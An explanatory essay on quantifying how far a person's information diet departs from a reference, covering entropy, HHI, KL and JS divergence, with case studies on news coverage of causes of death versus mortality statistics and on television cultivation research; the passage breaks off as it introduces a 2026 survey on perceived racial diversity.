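# Measuring how far a person's information diet departs from the wider world

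## What is being measured, and the arithmetic it needs

An information diet is the mix of information a person consumes over a period, including its topics (such as politics, sport or health), outlets, events and viewpoints. Researchers describe it as a set of shares that add up to 100%. They compare these shares with a second set, the reference distribution, which represents some picture of the wider world. The diet's distortion is the distance between the two sets. It is always relative to a stated reference, so a diet can be close to one reference and far from another.

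A person in the United States who followed the news every day from 2005 to 2024 might still have believed that crime kept rising. In Gallup surveys from those years, an average of 69% of Americans said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, according to *Perception and Reality*, a report by Lopez and Graham (2026) for the think tank Council on Criminal Justice. Crime rates fell in nearly every one of those years, from 3,973 offences per 100,000 people to 2,119 over the whole period, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from the study. About 20% more respondents saw a rise in the country than saw one in their own area. People know their own area partly at first hand and the country almost entirely through reports, so the difference is consistent with the idea that coverage contributes to the error, but does not establish it. Lopez and Graham leave media consumption to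 later work.

Such a reader may not have read a single false story. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, argued that an event is more likely to become news when its time-span fits the publication's rhythm. By this reasoning, a daily paper is more likely to report a murder, which begins and ends between two issues, than a decline in crime spread over twenty years. Their own example was that the press reports a dam's inauguration but not its construction. They inferred this from the psychology of perception without observing journalists at work, so it is only a plausible mechanism.

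### Where the idea comes from

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann described an island with no telegraph cable where English, French and German residents lived in 1914. A mail steamer came every sixty days. In mid-September its captain told them that their countries had been at war for over six weeks, during which they had gone on treating one another as friends. Their picture of the world was wrong only because their last newspaper was old. Lippmann called such a picture a "pseudo-environment". People respond to the picture, but their acts have consequences in the real environment.

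Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) gave the worry a newer form, that personalised ranking gradually narrows what each person sees. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computational research, describes the evidence for this as mixed across platforms and metrics. Clay Johnson's *The Information Diet* (2012) compared information to food. *Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2015) took the metaphor from Johnson and defined a person's information diet as the fraction of their information that falls under each topic.

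### From event to belief

Galtung and Ruge drew the path of news as a chain. It runs from world events through the media's perception of them to a media image, and from there through a person's own perception to a personal image. Selection and distortion enter at both acts of perception. Online platforms have added steps in the middle, and a chain that fits present-day data has six links:

- **Events:** what happens in the world.
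- **Coverage:** what journalists and other authors publish about it.
- **Supply:** all the items that could have reached a particular person.
- **Exposure:** the items that an editor, a friend or a ranking system put in front of that person, whether or not the person read them.
- **Consumption:** the items the person opened, read or watched, as far as the data show.
- **Belief:** what the person then takes to be true.

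A measurement compares two of these links. Comparing coverage with events tests how well the press reflects them. Comparing exposure with supply shows how editors, friends and ranking systems filtered the available material, and comparing consumption with exposure shows what the reader chose from what reached them. Because comparing consumption with events combines all of these steps, it is the least useful comparison for deciding who is responsible, though it is the most interesting to the reader.

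Researchers often lack data for the link they care about. Kulshrestha and colleagues, who compared Twitter diets with a printed newspaper, could not know which tweets a user had read, so they counted every tweet the user received, which is exposure in the terms used here. Wang and colleagues warn against treating what a system shows people as evidence of what they prefer.

The last link, belief, is the hardest to infer from the others. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) found in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* that the heaviest newspaper readers answered 40% more political knowledge questions correctly than the lightest. For television news the difference was 8%. People who got their news most often from social media scored 21% lower than those who never did, and for messaging apps the gap was 66%. The analysis controlled for education, ideology and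 political interest, among other things, but it relies on surveys, and people who already know more about politics may choose newspapers.

In *The Perception Gap*, a report for the organisation More in Common, Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) asked 2,100 Americans what they believed on contested issues and what they thought the other party's supporters believed. Those who read the news "most of the time" misjudged their opponents nearly three times as badly as those who read it "only now and then", though Yudkin and his co-authors say they cannot prove causation. By contrast, *Misperceptions of Public Opinion During Crises* found that regular news readers in Switzerland had a more accurate view of public opinion. It drew on 36,667 survey responses about masks, a contact-tracing app and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic.

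These findings can all be right. Who holds an office, what one's opponents think and how many neighbours support a vaccine are separate things to know, and the same diet may improve a person's knowledge of one while harming their knowledge of another. A diet score therefore can't replace a test of what the person knows.

### Narrow, disproportionate, false

People make three different complaints about information diets, and each needs its own evidence.

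A diet is *narrow* when most of it falls into a few categories. A cardiologist who reads only about heart disease has a narrow diet, and the share of reading in each category is enough to show it.

A diet is *disproportionate* when its shares differ from those of a reference. The cardiologist's reading is disproportionate relative to the general public's, but perhaps not relative to other cardiologists'. The reader who thinks crime is rising may have a broad diet, including plenty of sport, business and foreign news, and still read far more about crime than the statistics warrant.

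A diet contains *falsehoods* when items in it are untrue, and finding them requires checking the items. *A Test of the News* (Lippmann and Merz, 1920) checked three years of New York Times reporting on the Russian revolution and counted ninety-one reports that the Bolshevik regime was on the verge of collapse, along with reports of events and atrocities that never took place. These reports would have been just as wrong if the newspaper had given Russia the right amount of space. The formulas below cannot detect this kind of error, because they use only shares.

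### Three choices behind every score

**What to count.** Suppose that in one day a reader opens eight political items for a minute each and two health articles for sixteen minutes each. The diet is 80% politics and 20% health by items, but 20% politics and 80% health by minutes, and both counts are valid.

A third option is to estimate attention. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), a framework for scoring news recommender systems, gives items less weight the further down a list they are, since users are less likely to see them there. If a list of five recommendations has a political item at the top and four health items below it, politics makes up 20% of the list. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its share rises to 44%. A gentler discount, common in research on search engines, gives 34%. Vrijenhoek and colleagues prefer the steeper one because visitors to a news site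 interact with only a small part of a long page. Both sets of weights are assumptions about attention, and an analyst who has reading times would do better to use those instead.

**Which categories to use.** The categories may be topics, outlets, individual news stories or viewpoints. A person who reads about many topics in a single outlet looks broad when measured by topic but narrow when measured by outlet. The result also depends on how fine the categories are. If an analyst merges politics and health into "public affairs", the reader above, who reads only about those two subjects, has a single category. Any reference made up of the same two subjects has the same single category, so the distortion between them disappears. Merging categories can hide distortion but cannot create it.

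Measures of belief have the same problem, with questions in place of categories. More in Common concedes that different statements would probably have produced different perception gaps, and puts more weight on which people have larger gaps than on the exact size of the gaps.

The reference against which a person's information diet is compared may be a table of official statistics, the contents of a newspaper, other people's diets, the supply of available content, an unranked feed or a democratic ideal. The framework by Vrijenhoek and colleagues allows several references, including the available articles, the user's own reading history and the recommendations that other users received. Choosing the reference is the difficult part, and the arithmetic doesn't help because it works equally well with any of them.

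### Four formulas

Below, pᵢ is the share of category i in the diet, qᵢ is its share in the reference, and Σ is the sum over all categories.

Two of the formulas measure diversity, that is, how evenly a diet spreads over its categories. They use no reference. The first is **entropy**:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which category the next item will come from. It is 0 when everything falls into one category and highest when all categories have equal shares. The maximum rises with the number of categories, from 1 bit for two to about 4.2 bits for eighteen. Wang and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum when they follow a user's exposure over time, and anyone comparing studies that use different numbers of categories needs to do the same.

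The second is the **concentration index**, or HHI (Herfindahl–Hirschman index), which economists use to describe how far a few firms dominate a market:

HHI(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The sum of the squared category shares equals the chance that two items, drawn at random from the diet with replacement, belong to the same category. It moves in the opposite direction to entropy, reaching 1 when everything falls into one category and its lowest value when the shares are equal.

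The other two formulas measure distortion and need a reference. **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly the reference approximates the diet. It is the average number of extra bits per item needed to record the diet with a code designed for the reference. It is 0 when the two are identical and has no upper limit.

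**JS divergence** (Jensen–Shannon divergence) compares the diet and the reference with the midpoint between them, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2, and averages the two results:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that have no category in common.

### A worked example

The reader from above, counted by items, has 80% politics and 20% health. Let the reference be 20% politics and 80% health.

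The entropy of the diet is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. The reference contains the same two shares in the opposite order, so its entropy is also 0.72 bits. The concentration index is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for both, so neither measure of diversity distinguishes the diet from the reference.

KL divergence gives a different result, 1.2 bits. Politics has four times its reference share and contributes 0.8 × log₂ 4 = 1.6, while health has a quarter of its reference share and contributes 0.2 × log₂ ¼ = −0.4. For JS divergence, the midpoint is 50% politics and 50% health. Each distribution is 0.28 bits from that midpoint, so the result is also 0.28 bits.

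The table adds three other readers and compares each with the same reference.

| Politics / health in the diet | Entropy (bits) | HHI | KL divergence (bits) | JS divergence | Square root of JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

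The second reader has the most diverse diet of the four, but the third reader's diet is the least distorted. If the third reader followed advice to read more widely, their diet would move away from the reference. The third row also describes the first reader's diet when it is measured in minutes instead of items. Changing the unit reduces the distortion from 1.2 bits to zero, although the reading is the same.

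Entropy is commonly used to compare the supply with a user's exposure. Wang and colleagues suggest this comparison and treat a much lower entropy for exposure as a sign of isolation. The comparison detects narrowing but can miss a shift from one subject to another. If the supply were 20% politics and 80% health and a feed showed the reverse, the two entropies would be equal. An analyst needs a divergence to detect that shift.

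KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The order makes no difference in the first row, because the two distributions are mirror images. For the evenly split reader, D(p‖q) is 0.32 bits and D(q‖p) is 0.28. For the reader who sees only politics, D(p‖q) is 2.32 bits and D(q‖p) is infinite, because the reference includes health and the diet does not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues avoid infinite values by smoothing, which means mixing a small fraction of each distribution into the other. The score then depends on the fraction chosen. With a fraction of 1% the infinite value becomes 4.8 bits, and with 0.1% it becomes 7.5. Real diets with many fine categories nearly always have empty ones, so anyone publishing a KL figure should state the order and the smoothing.

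JS divergence is the same in both directions and stays finite without smoothing, which makes it easier to explain to a reader or an editor. But its published values are not always comparable. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use the name "JS divergence" for the square root of the formula above, because the square root meets the mathematical requirements for a distance, including the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With the square root, the first reader scores 0.53 instead of 0.28. An author who uses natural logarithms and no square root would report 0.19 for the same diet and reference.

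## Causes of death in the news compared with death statistics

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) records one main cause for every death in the country, so the shares of the causes add up to 100%. Death statistics are an unusually firm reference because these shares don't depend on anyone's judgment of which causes matter. A researcher can sort a newspaper's reports into the same causes and compare the two sets of shares.

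In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the causes of death reported in newspapers with death statistics. They checked two local dailies, the Eugene Register-Guard in Oregon and the Standard-Times of New Bedford, Massachusetts, for every day of alternate months over a year. The papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, although diseases killed roughly ninety times as many people.

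*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) counts the deaths reported in the Oregon newspaper over 184 days of 1975. The newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 111 from disease, and gave homicide about seven times as many square inches as disease. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. Of the 41 causes of death on the study's list, 19 never appeared in the newspaper, including diabetes and breast cancer.

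### The 2018 and 2025 comparisons

Shen, an undergraduate at the University of California, San Diego, brought the comparison to a much larger audience in 2018. He took the ten leading causes of death in the United States and added terrorism, homicide and drug overdoses. He then compared each cause's share of deaths with its share of Google searches and of mentions in the New York Times and the Guardian, as the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) describes. Heart disease and kidney disease received about a tenth of the coverage proportionate to their share of deaths. Homicide received 31 times its proportionate coverage and terrorism 3,900 times, according to Owen (2019), writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab.

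Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeated the exercise with deaths and articles from 2023. It covers the twelve leading causes of death plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Together these caused 2.31 million deaths, about 75% of the US total. (The article gives 76%, a figure that predates a correction for double-counted overdoses.) The CDC does not count terrorism separately, so the 16 terrorism deaths come from the Global Terrorism Index. The outlets are the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website, chosen because they are large and differ politically.

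The article counts come from Media Cloud, an open archive of online news. Acisu (2025) explains the search in a methodology document, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?* To count towards a cause, an article had to contain at least one keyword from a list and a combination of related terms within 1,000 words of one another. The second condition removed most passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary. It cut the New York Times count for heart disease from 1,028 articles to 436, and for cancer from 2,163 to 625. Acisu also adjusted the searches by hand, for example by excluding articles about golf from the count for strokes.

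The table gives each cause's share of the deaths and of the articles. The "ratio" column is the New York Times share divided by the share of deaths, so a value above 1 means the newspaper overrepresents that cause. The last column is the cause's contribution to the JS divergence between the New York Times and the death statistics, calculated from the published shares.

| Cause | Deaths | New York Times | Washington Post | Fox News | Ratio | Part of JS |
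|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| Cancer | 26.6% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0.15 | 0.067 |
| Accidents, without overdoses | 7.8% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| Stroke | 7.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| Chronic lower respiratory disease | 6.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 4.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.012 |
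| Diabetes | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Kidney disease | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| Liver disease | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| Covid-19 | 2.2% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| Suicide | 2.1% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.000 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 4.2 | 0.013 |
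| Homicide | 1.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% | 52.4% | 43 | 0.181 |
| Terrorism | 0.001% | 18.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 18,241 | 0.091 |

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received about 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together caused about 1% of the deaths and received 58% to 63% of the coverage, depending on the outlet.

The JS divergence from the death statistics is 0.51 for the New York Times, 0.51 for the Washington Post and 0.57 for Fox News. Between the New York Times and Fox News it is only 0.02. Switching from one to the other would therefore barely change the mix of causes of death a person is offered, though the two may cover the same murder very differently.

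### How far the counts can be trusted

The keywords cover more than deaths. The homicide list includes "assault", "violent crime" and "domestic violence", so an article about an attack that everyone survived can count. The overdose list includes "addiction" and "drug use", while the matching deaths include only those the CDC classes as accidental poisoning by narcotics and hallucinogens. Acisu defends the broad approach by arguing that an article about insulin prices also makes readers aware of diabetes. That is reasonable, but it means comparing deaths with attention to a subject, which is a looser comparison than Combs and Slovic's between deaths and reported deaths.

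The mismatch is probably largest for terrorism. The reference contains only deaths in the United States, but the searches also picked up terrorism in foreign conflicts. One of the keywords is "hostage", and Hamas took hostages when it attacked Israel in October 2023. Much of the 18% in the New York Times may therefore concern deaths that the reference leaves out.

As a check, Acisu counted every article that mentioned a keyword even once. This raised the totals, often to double or more, but did not change the overall pattern. Covid-19 gained most, because so many articles about schools or the economy mention the pandemic once. Acisu also repeated the search across more than 200 national news sources and found more coverage of cancer and Covid-19 and somewhat less of terrorism. The JS divergence for this larger group, calculated from the published shares, is 0.46, a little lower than for any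 of the three outlets. The group's coverage is still far closer to theirs than to the death statistics.

Acisu also compared coverage with worldwide deaths, since a large American newspaper might reasonably aim to cover the world. The latest global figures were from 2021, when Covid-19 dominated the news. Homicide and terrorism were still heavily overrepresented, and malaria and tuberculosis received almost no coverage.

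### Why 18,000 times matters less than it sounds

The ratio for terrorism is the study's most striking number and its least stable. Terrorism accounted for 16 of 2.31 million deaths, or 0.0007%. The code in Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis* rounds this to 0.001% before calculating the ratio. Without the rounding, the ratio would be about 26,000. If one more attack had killed a hundred people and the coverage had stayed the same, the ratio would have dropped to about 3,600. Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025), a summary of the same study, gives the ratio as "nearly 4,000 times", which matches Shen's 2018 result, not the new one.

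JS divergence does not have this weakness. A cause with share p in the coverage, share q in the deaths and midpoint m contributes

½ [ p log₂ (p / m) + q log₂ (q / m) ]

As q shrinks towards zero, m approaches p/2. The first logarithm approaches log₂ 2 = 1 and the second term vanishes, so the contribution approaches p/2. Terrorism has 18.2% of the New York Times coverage, so it can never contribute more than 0.091, however few people it kills, and it is almost at that limit. Heart disease is underrepresented only tenfold, but it contributes slightly more because so many people die of it.

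KL divergence has no such ceiling. With the coverage as the first distribution and the deaths as the second, it comes to 4.8 bits, of which terrorism alone accounts for 2.6. An analyst using KL would therefore conclude that terrorism contributes most to the gap between coverage and deaths, while one using JS would conclude that homicide does, at 0.18 out of 0.51.

Merging categories also changes the ratio far more than it changes the JS divergence. Combining homicide and terrorism into one violence category would give a ratio of 62 and remove the figure of 18,000, but it would lower the JS divergence by only 0.002.

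### From coverage to belief

Lichtenstein and colleagues wanted to know whether people's ideas about death are skewed in the same way as newspaper coverage. They recruited 74 people through a student newspaper and asked them to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. For scale, the researchers told some participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

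On a logarithmic scale, the average estimates correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.89 and 0.91 in the two groups), but people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Compared with this overall trend, estimates for tornadoes, floods and homicide were high, and those for asthma, diabetes and heart disease were low.

Later accounts often shorten this to "people overestimate homicide", which is misleading. The group that started from motor vehicle accidents put homicides at 8,441 a year, less than half the true figure of 18,860. That was high only in comparison with their estimates for other causes. They underestimated stroke far more, putting it at 10,668 deaths when the true number was about 209,000.

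The number of deaths that the Register-Guard reported from each cause correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with the departures of people's estimates from the trend predicted by the true frequencies. Coverage therefore accounts for about a third of the variance in those departures, which is a small share of the total because the true frequencies account for about 80% of the variance in the estimates. These are also only correlations, based on one local newspaper and a small group of volunteers. In a further experiment, warning participants that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them did not improve their judgements.

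Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested whether the pattern held in two later studies, one German and one Swiss. Both had collected people's estimates of deaths and measures of media coverage for most of the same causes. He ranked the causes by actual deaths, by coverage and by estimates, then checked whether dramatic causes such as homicide and tornadoes ranked higher by coverage and estimates than by actual deaths.

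Dramatic causes of death clearly ranked too high in the news coverage. Pachur reports the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. For the coverage, the factor across the three studies was about 2,400. For people's estimates, it was 8.2 in the original American data but 0.22 in both the German and the Swiss data. The combined factor for the estimates was 0.14, so the data were about seven times more probable if people did not rank dramatic causes too high. Coverage did not help to predict the estimates once Pachur had allowed for the true frequencies (0.17), but the number of cases that people could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances did (120).

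This finding seriously challenges a claim that textbooks repeat, but it does not show that coverage has no effect. When Pachur added eight datasets that contained only estimates, the result became inconclusive, and one of the two analyses showed a small tendency to rank more dramatic causes too high. Ranks also miss some errors, because a person can overestimate homicide tenfold and still rank it correctly. Coverage may therefore explain around a third of the leftover error in the Oregon sample, and no reliable share of it in the later samples.

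Estimating deaths is also different from being afraid. Our World in Data cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The news may make people worry, or worried people may seek it out. Participants in Pachur's studies were also not asked whether a danger was growing, a question Americans got wrong year after year in Gallup's surveys on crime.

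### News is supposed to be unusual

FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) attributes the mismatch to the fact that nobody buys a newspaper to learn that heart disease killed about as many people yesterday as the day before. Our World in Data largely agrees. It does not want coverage to match the death statistics exactly, and it admits that its own articles don't match them either. It wants to warn readers against judging how often something happens by how often it appears in the news.

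The objection is a good reason not to blame editors for every departure from the death statistics, but it explains the numbers less well. Suppose a newspaper gave each death space in proportion to how surprising its cause was, measured as −log₂ q (the quantity that entropy averages), where q is the cause's share of deaths. A death by homicide would count for 6.7 bits and a death from heart disease for 1.8. Homicide would then get about 2% of the coverage instead of 1%, but it got 42% in the New York Times.

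In the study, overdoses and influenza caused nearly the same number of deaths, yet the New York Times published almost five times as many articles on overdoses. Rarity can't explain this difference, so other factors must be involved, such as crime, blame, politics or the short time-span that Galtung and Ruge thought suited a daily paper.

A better objection is that a simple count of deaths is the wrong reference. Several others have a good claim.

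Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give homicide more weight, because homicide victims tend to be much younger than people who die of heart disease. If each homicide counted five times as much as any other death, homicide's share of the reference would rise from 1% to 4.7%, and The New York Times would still overrepresent it ninefold.

In a footnote that Owen quotes, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data argues that some imbalance makes sense if information saves lives, as when a reader recognises a symptom and sees a doctor. If every homicide were preventable but only a quarter of other deaths were, weighting deaths by preventability would make homicide 3.8% of the reference. Weighting by age as well raises that share to 16%, which reduces homicide's overrepresentation in the news to about 2.6 times. These weights are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that a defensible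 change of reference can remove most of the apparent excess for homicide. The change does not justify how little coverage heart disease gets, since much heart disease is also preventable.

Comparing coverage with the change in deaths since last year is closest to what the word "news" suggests, since a cause would deserve attention when its death toll changes. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* describes how Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, collected monthly death counts for fourteen risks and articles from several major newspapers between 1999 and 2020. According to Our World in Data, changes in death rates accounted for only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

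### From an outlet to one reader

All of these studies measure what outlets published, but each person reads only part of it. A New York Times reader who opened every article in the 2025 study except those on homicide and terrorism would have a JS divergence of 0.25 from the death statistics, half that of the newspaper as a whole, while another reader might open almost nothing but articles on homicide.

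Scoring a real person would require a record of the articles they opened, preferably with reading times. Someone would then have to assign each article to its main subject, because a keyword search accurate enough for 15,000 articles can be badly wrong on thirty. The record would also need to be long, because a short one can differ from the death statistics by chance. If a person read twenty articles drawn at random in proportion to US deaths, the JS divergence from those statistics would still average a little over 0.1. With two hundred articles, the average would be about 0.01.

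The analyst would also have to decide whose deaths to use. A twenty-year-old and an eighty-year-old face very different risks, so national death statistics might be a good reference for judging their beliefs about what people in the country die of, but a poor one for judging their beliefs about their own risks.

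## Television's world compared with the census and crime figures

Researchers can compare the ages, jobs and crime rate in television drama with official figures, as they compared newspapers with death statistics. George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began doing so in 1967. He also asked whether people who watch more television have beliefs closer to what it shows. He called television's gradual influence on beliefs cultivation. His surveys recorded how much each respondent watched, whereas Lichtenstein and colleagues compared one group's estimates with one newspaper, without relating each person's errors to how much that person had read.

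### Counting the people on the screen

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) describe the first step in *Violence profile no. 11*. Each year the team videotaped a week of American network drama, including films and children's cartoons, and by 1979 it had analysed 1,674 programmes. Separate pairs of coders watched the same programme and recorded the characters' sex, age, race and class, and whether they committed or suffered violence.

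Men made up 71% of the major characters in prime-time drama from 1969 to 1979 (1,980 men and 814 women), but about 49% of the US population, a JS divergence of about 0.04. Only 19% of the married women on screen had a job, while over 40% of married American women were in the labour force at the time.

The gap for violence was far wider. Between 1969 and 1976, 64% of major characters and 30% of all characters in prime-time drama committed or suffered violence. The team's real-world figure was 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people.

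Television drama was clearly much more violent than American life, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures measure different things. The crime figure covers a year, while a character's record covers one programme. A survey of crime victims gave 3.3 violent crimes per 100 people, ten times the crime figure. The coders also counted accidents, natural disasters and comic violence, which don't appear in crime statistics.

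### The cultivation differential

In the second step, the team turned such gaps into survey questions. Each had a "television answer", closer to the world shown in drama, and usually a "real-world answer", closer to official figures. One question asked how many people out of 100 were involved in some kind of violence in a given week. Respondents could choose about one or about ten, and ten was the television answer.

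The **cultivation differential** is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. In the surveys that Gerbner and his co-authors analysed, light viewers generally watched less than two hours a day and heavy viewers more than four. The table shows the results for the statement "Crime in the nation is rising" in a national survey from March 1979.

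| Group | Light viewers who agreed | Heavy viewers who agreed | Cultivation differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 94% | 98% | +4 |
| Cities under 250,000 people | 89% | 100% | +11 |
| Outside metropolitan areas | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Family income over $25,000 | 96% | 95% | −1 |

Because 94% of light viewers already agreed that crime was rising, the overall differential between heavy and light viewers could not have exceeded 6 points. The differential also leaves out medium viewers, who made up over two-fifths of this sample. Police figures did show crime rising in the late 1970s, so the television answer was correct.

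The question about weekly violence has the opposite problem, because even its real-world answer is too high. A rate of 3.3 violent crimes per 100 people a year is about 0.06 per 100 a week, so a person who answers "one in a hundred" overestimates violent crime about sixteenfold. "Some kind of violence" also covers more than crime, so the true answer can't be determined. The differential therefore shows which way heavy viewers lean compared with light viewers, but not how accurate either group is.

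Later summaries often omit this distinction. For another cultivation question, the textbook *A First Look* reports that heavy viewers believe 5% of society works in law enforcement, while light viewers believe 1%. But the survey offered those two numbers as the choices, so respondents did not give their own estimates.

For some questions, the "television answer" doesn't match what television showed. Gerbner and colleagues asked whether elderly people were more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime, which they were not. The differential was −3 points among respondents under 30, +4 in the middle group and +13 among those over 55, which the team counted among its strongest results. Yet in the team's own coding, older characters were less likely than others to be involved in violence. The shares were 45% for older men and 60% for all men, and 26% for older women and 40%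 for all women. Older women who were involved were mostly victims, and viewers may have learned from that, but the coders' figures don't support the belief that elderly people are the most likely victims.

### What counts as heavy viewing

The surveys recorded how many hours people watched but not what they watched. Gerbner argued that most people watch unselectively and that the same patterns run through nearly all drama, so he treated viewers as watching the same mix of television in different amounts. If that is wrong, the surveys mistakenly count someone who watches five hours of sport a day as heavily exposed to violent drama.

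How many hours people watch is also uncertain. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, found that cultivation researchers had always relied on what people said they watched, never on direct observation. When one pair of researchers collected both viewing diaries and general ratings of how often people watched each type of programme, the two measures agreed poorly for every type except cartoons.

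Studies also set the boundaries between light and heavy viewing differently. A person who watches three hours a day would be a medium viewer in one of the studies that Potter reviewed, a heavy viewer in another, and an "excessive" viewer in a third, which used weekly totals. Differentials calculated with different boundaries are therefore hard to compare.

### Hirsch's reanalysis

The most damaging criticism came from Paul Hirsch, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. In two articles from 1980 and 1981, he reanalysed data from the General Social Survey, a national survey that had supplied much of Gerbner's evidence.

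Hirsch separated people who never watched television from other light viewers, and people who watched eight hours or more a day from other heavy viewers. If television makes people fearful, those who never watch should be the least fearful and those who watch most should be the most fearful. Instead, non-viewers tended to be more fearful and alienated than light viewers, and people who watched eight hours or more tended to be less so than other heavy viewers.

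Poorer and less educated people watch more television, and they have other reasons to be afraid or to distrust others. Controlling for income alone leaves the influence of education in the result, so Hirsch controlled for several such characteristics at once. Little of the relationship with viewing remained. Michael Hughes, another sociologist, reached a similar result using the same survey.

Gerbner's team replied that non-viewers and extreme viewers were small, unusual groups. It also argued that an average close to zero could hide real effects in opposite directions. In what the team called **mainstreaming**, groups that disagree when they watch little television come to agree when they watch a lot. For example, white respondents who watched more were more mistrustful of other people, but non-white respondents, who were more mistrustful to begin with, were less so if they watched more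 (a correlation of −0.10).

The team found the same pattern for feelings of alienation, such as the belief that life is getting worse for the average person. Among people who had attended college, the correlation with viewing was 0.14 and did not change when the team controlled for eight characteristics at once. Among those who had not finished high school, it was close to zero with or without the controls. But the college result comes from only about 240 people, and the team examined many subgroups.

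It also proposed a second process, **resonance**, in which television has more influence when its message matches a person's surroundings. After controls, viewing correlated at 0.13 with an index of beliefs and fears about violence among low-income city dwellers, who probably lived in more dangerous areas, and at zero among high-income ones. Doob and Macdonald had found something similar in Toronto in 1979, but they concluded that local crime explained both the viewing and the fear.

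Both processes are plausible, but together they make the theory difficult to refute. In an already fearful group, mainstreaming can explain a finding that heavy viewers are as afraid as light viewers or less afraid, and resonance can explain a finding that they are more afraid. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to state in advance which process should apply to which group.

Following the same people over time provides better evidence about cause. Gerbner and colleagues surveyed New Jersey schoolchildren in successive years and found that those who watched more television became more fearful and mistrustful by the following year, after allowing for their earlier attitudes, IQ and social background. But fearful children also seemed to go on to watch more television. The team reasonably argued that both effects could be real, so a survey taken at a single moment mixes the two.

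### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Researchers have since pooled 3,842 results from 406 independent samples dating back to the 1970s. The average correlation between television viewing and the beliefs that cultivation theory predicts is 0.107, and it has changed little over the decades.

A correlation of 0.107 means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in answers (0.107 squared). If half the respondents are heavy viewers and half of all respondents give the television answer, that correlation corresponds to about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers giving it, a cultivation differential of about 11 points. A difference of that size could matter in an election or a jury pool, but how much a particular person watches is almost no help in predicting what that person believes.

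Gerbner and colleagues would regard this as an underestimate. Nearly everyone in their surveys lived with television to some extent, so the difference between light and heavy viewers would leave out whatever both groups had learned from it. The same is true of any influence that reaches everyone, but it also means that the surveys cannot measure how much is left out.

In the pooled results, total viewing hours predict beliefs better on average than hours spent on a relevant type of programme, although this advantage has weakened over time. This is puzzling if beliefs reflect the content of a person's viewing, because hours spent on the relevant programmes should then be the better predictor. Supporters take the result as confirmation that the message is the same across television. It would also be expected if long viewing hours were partly a sign of something else, such as poor health or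 having little money for other activities.

### Perceived racial diversity in the United States

A more recent survey replaces the single measure of viewing with separate measures of personal contact, news and social media. For *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked Americans in May and June 2024 to estimate what percentage of people in each of their social circle, neighbourhood, city, state and country were white, Hispanic, black, Asian or of another race. The final sample contained 866 people, 544 of them white.

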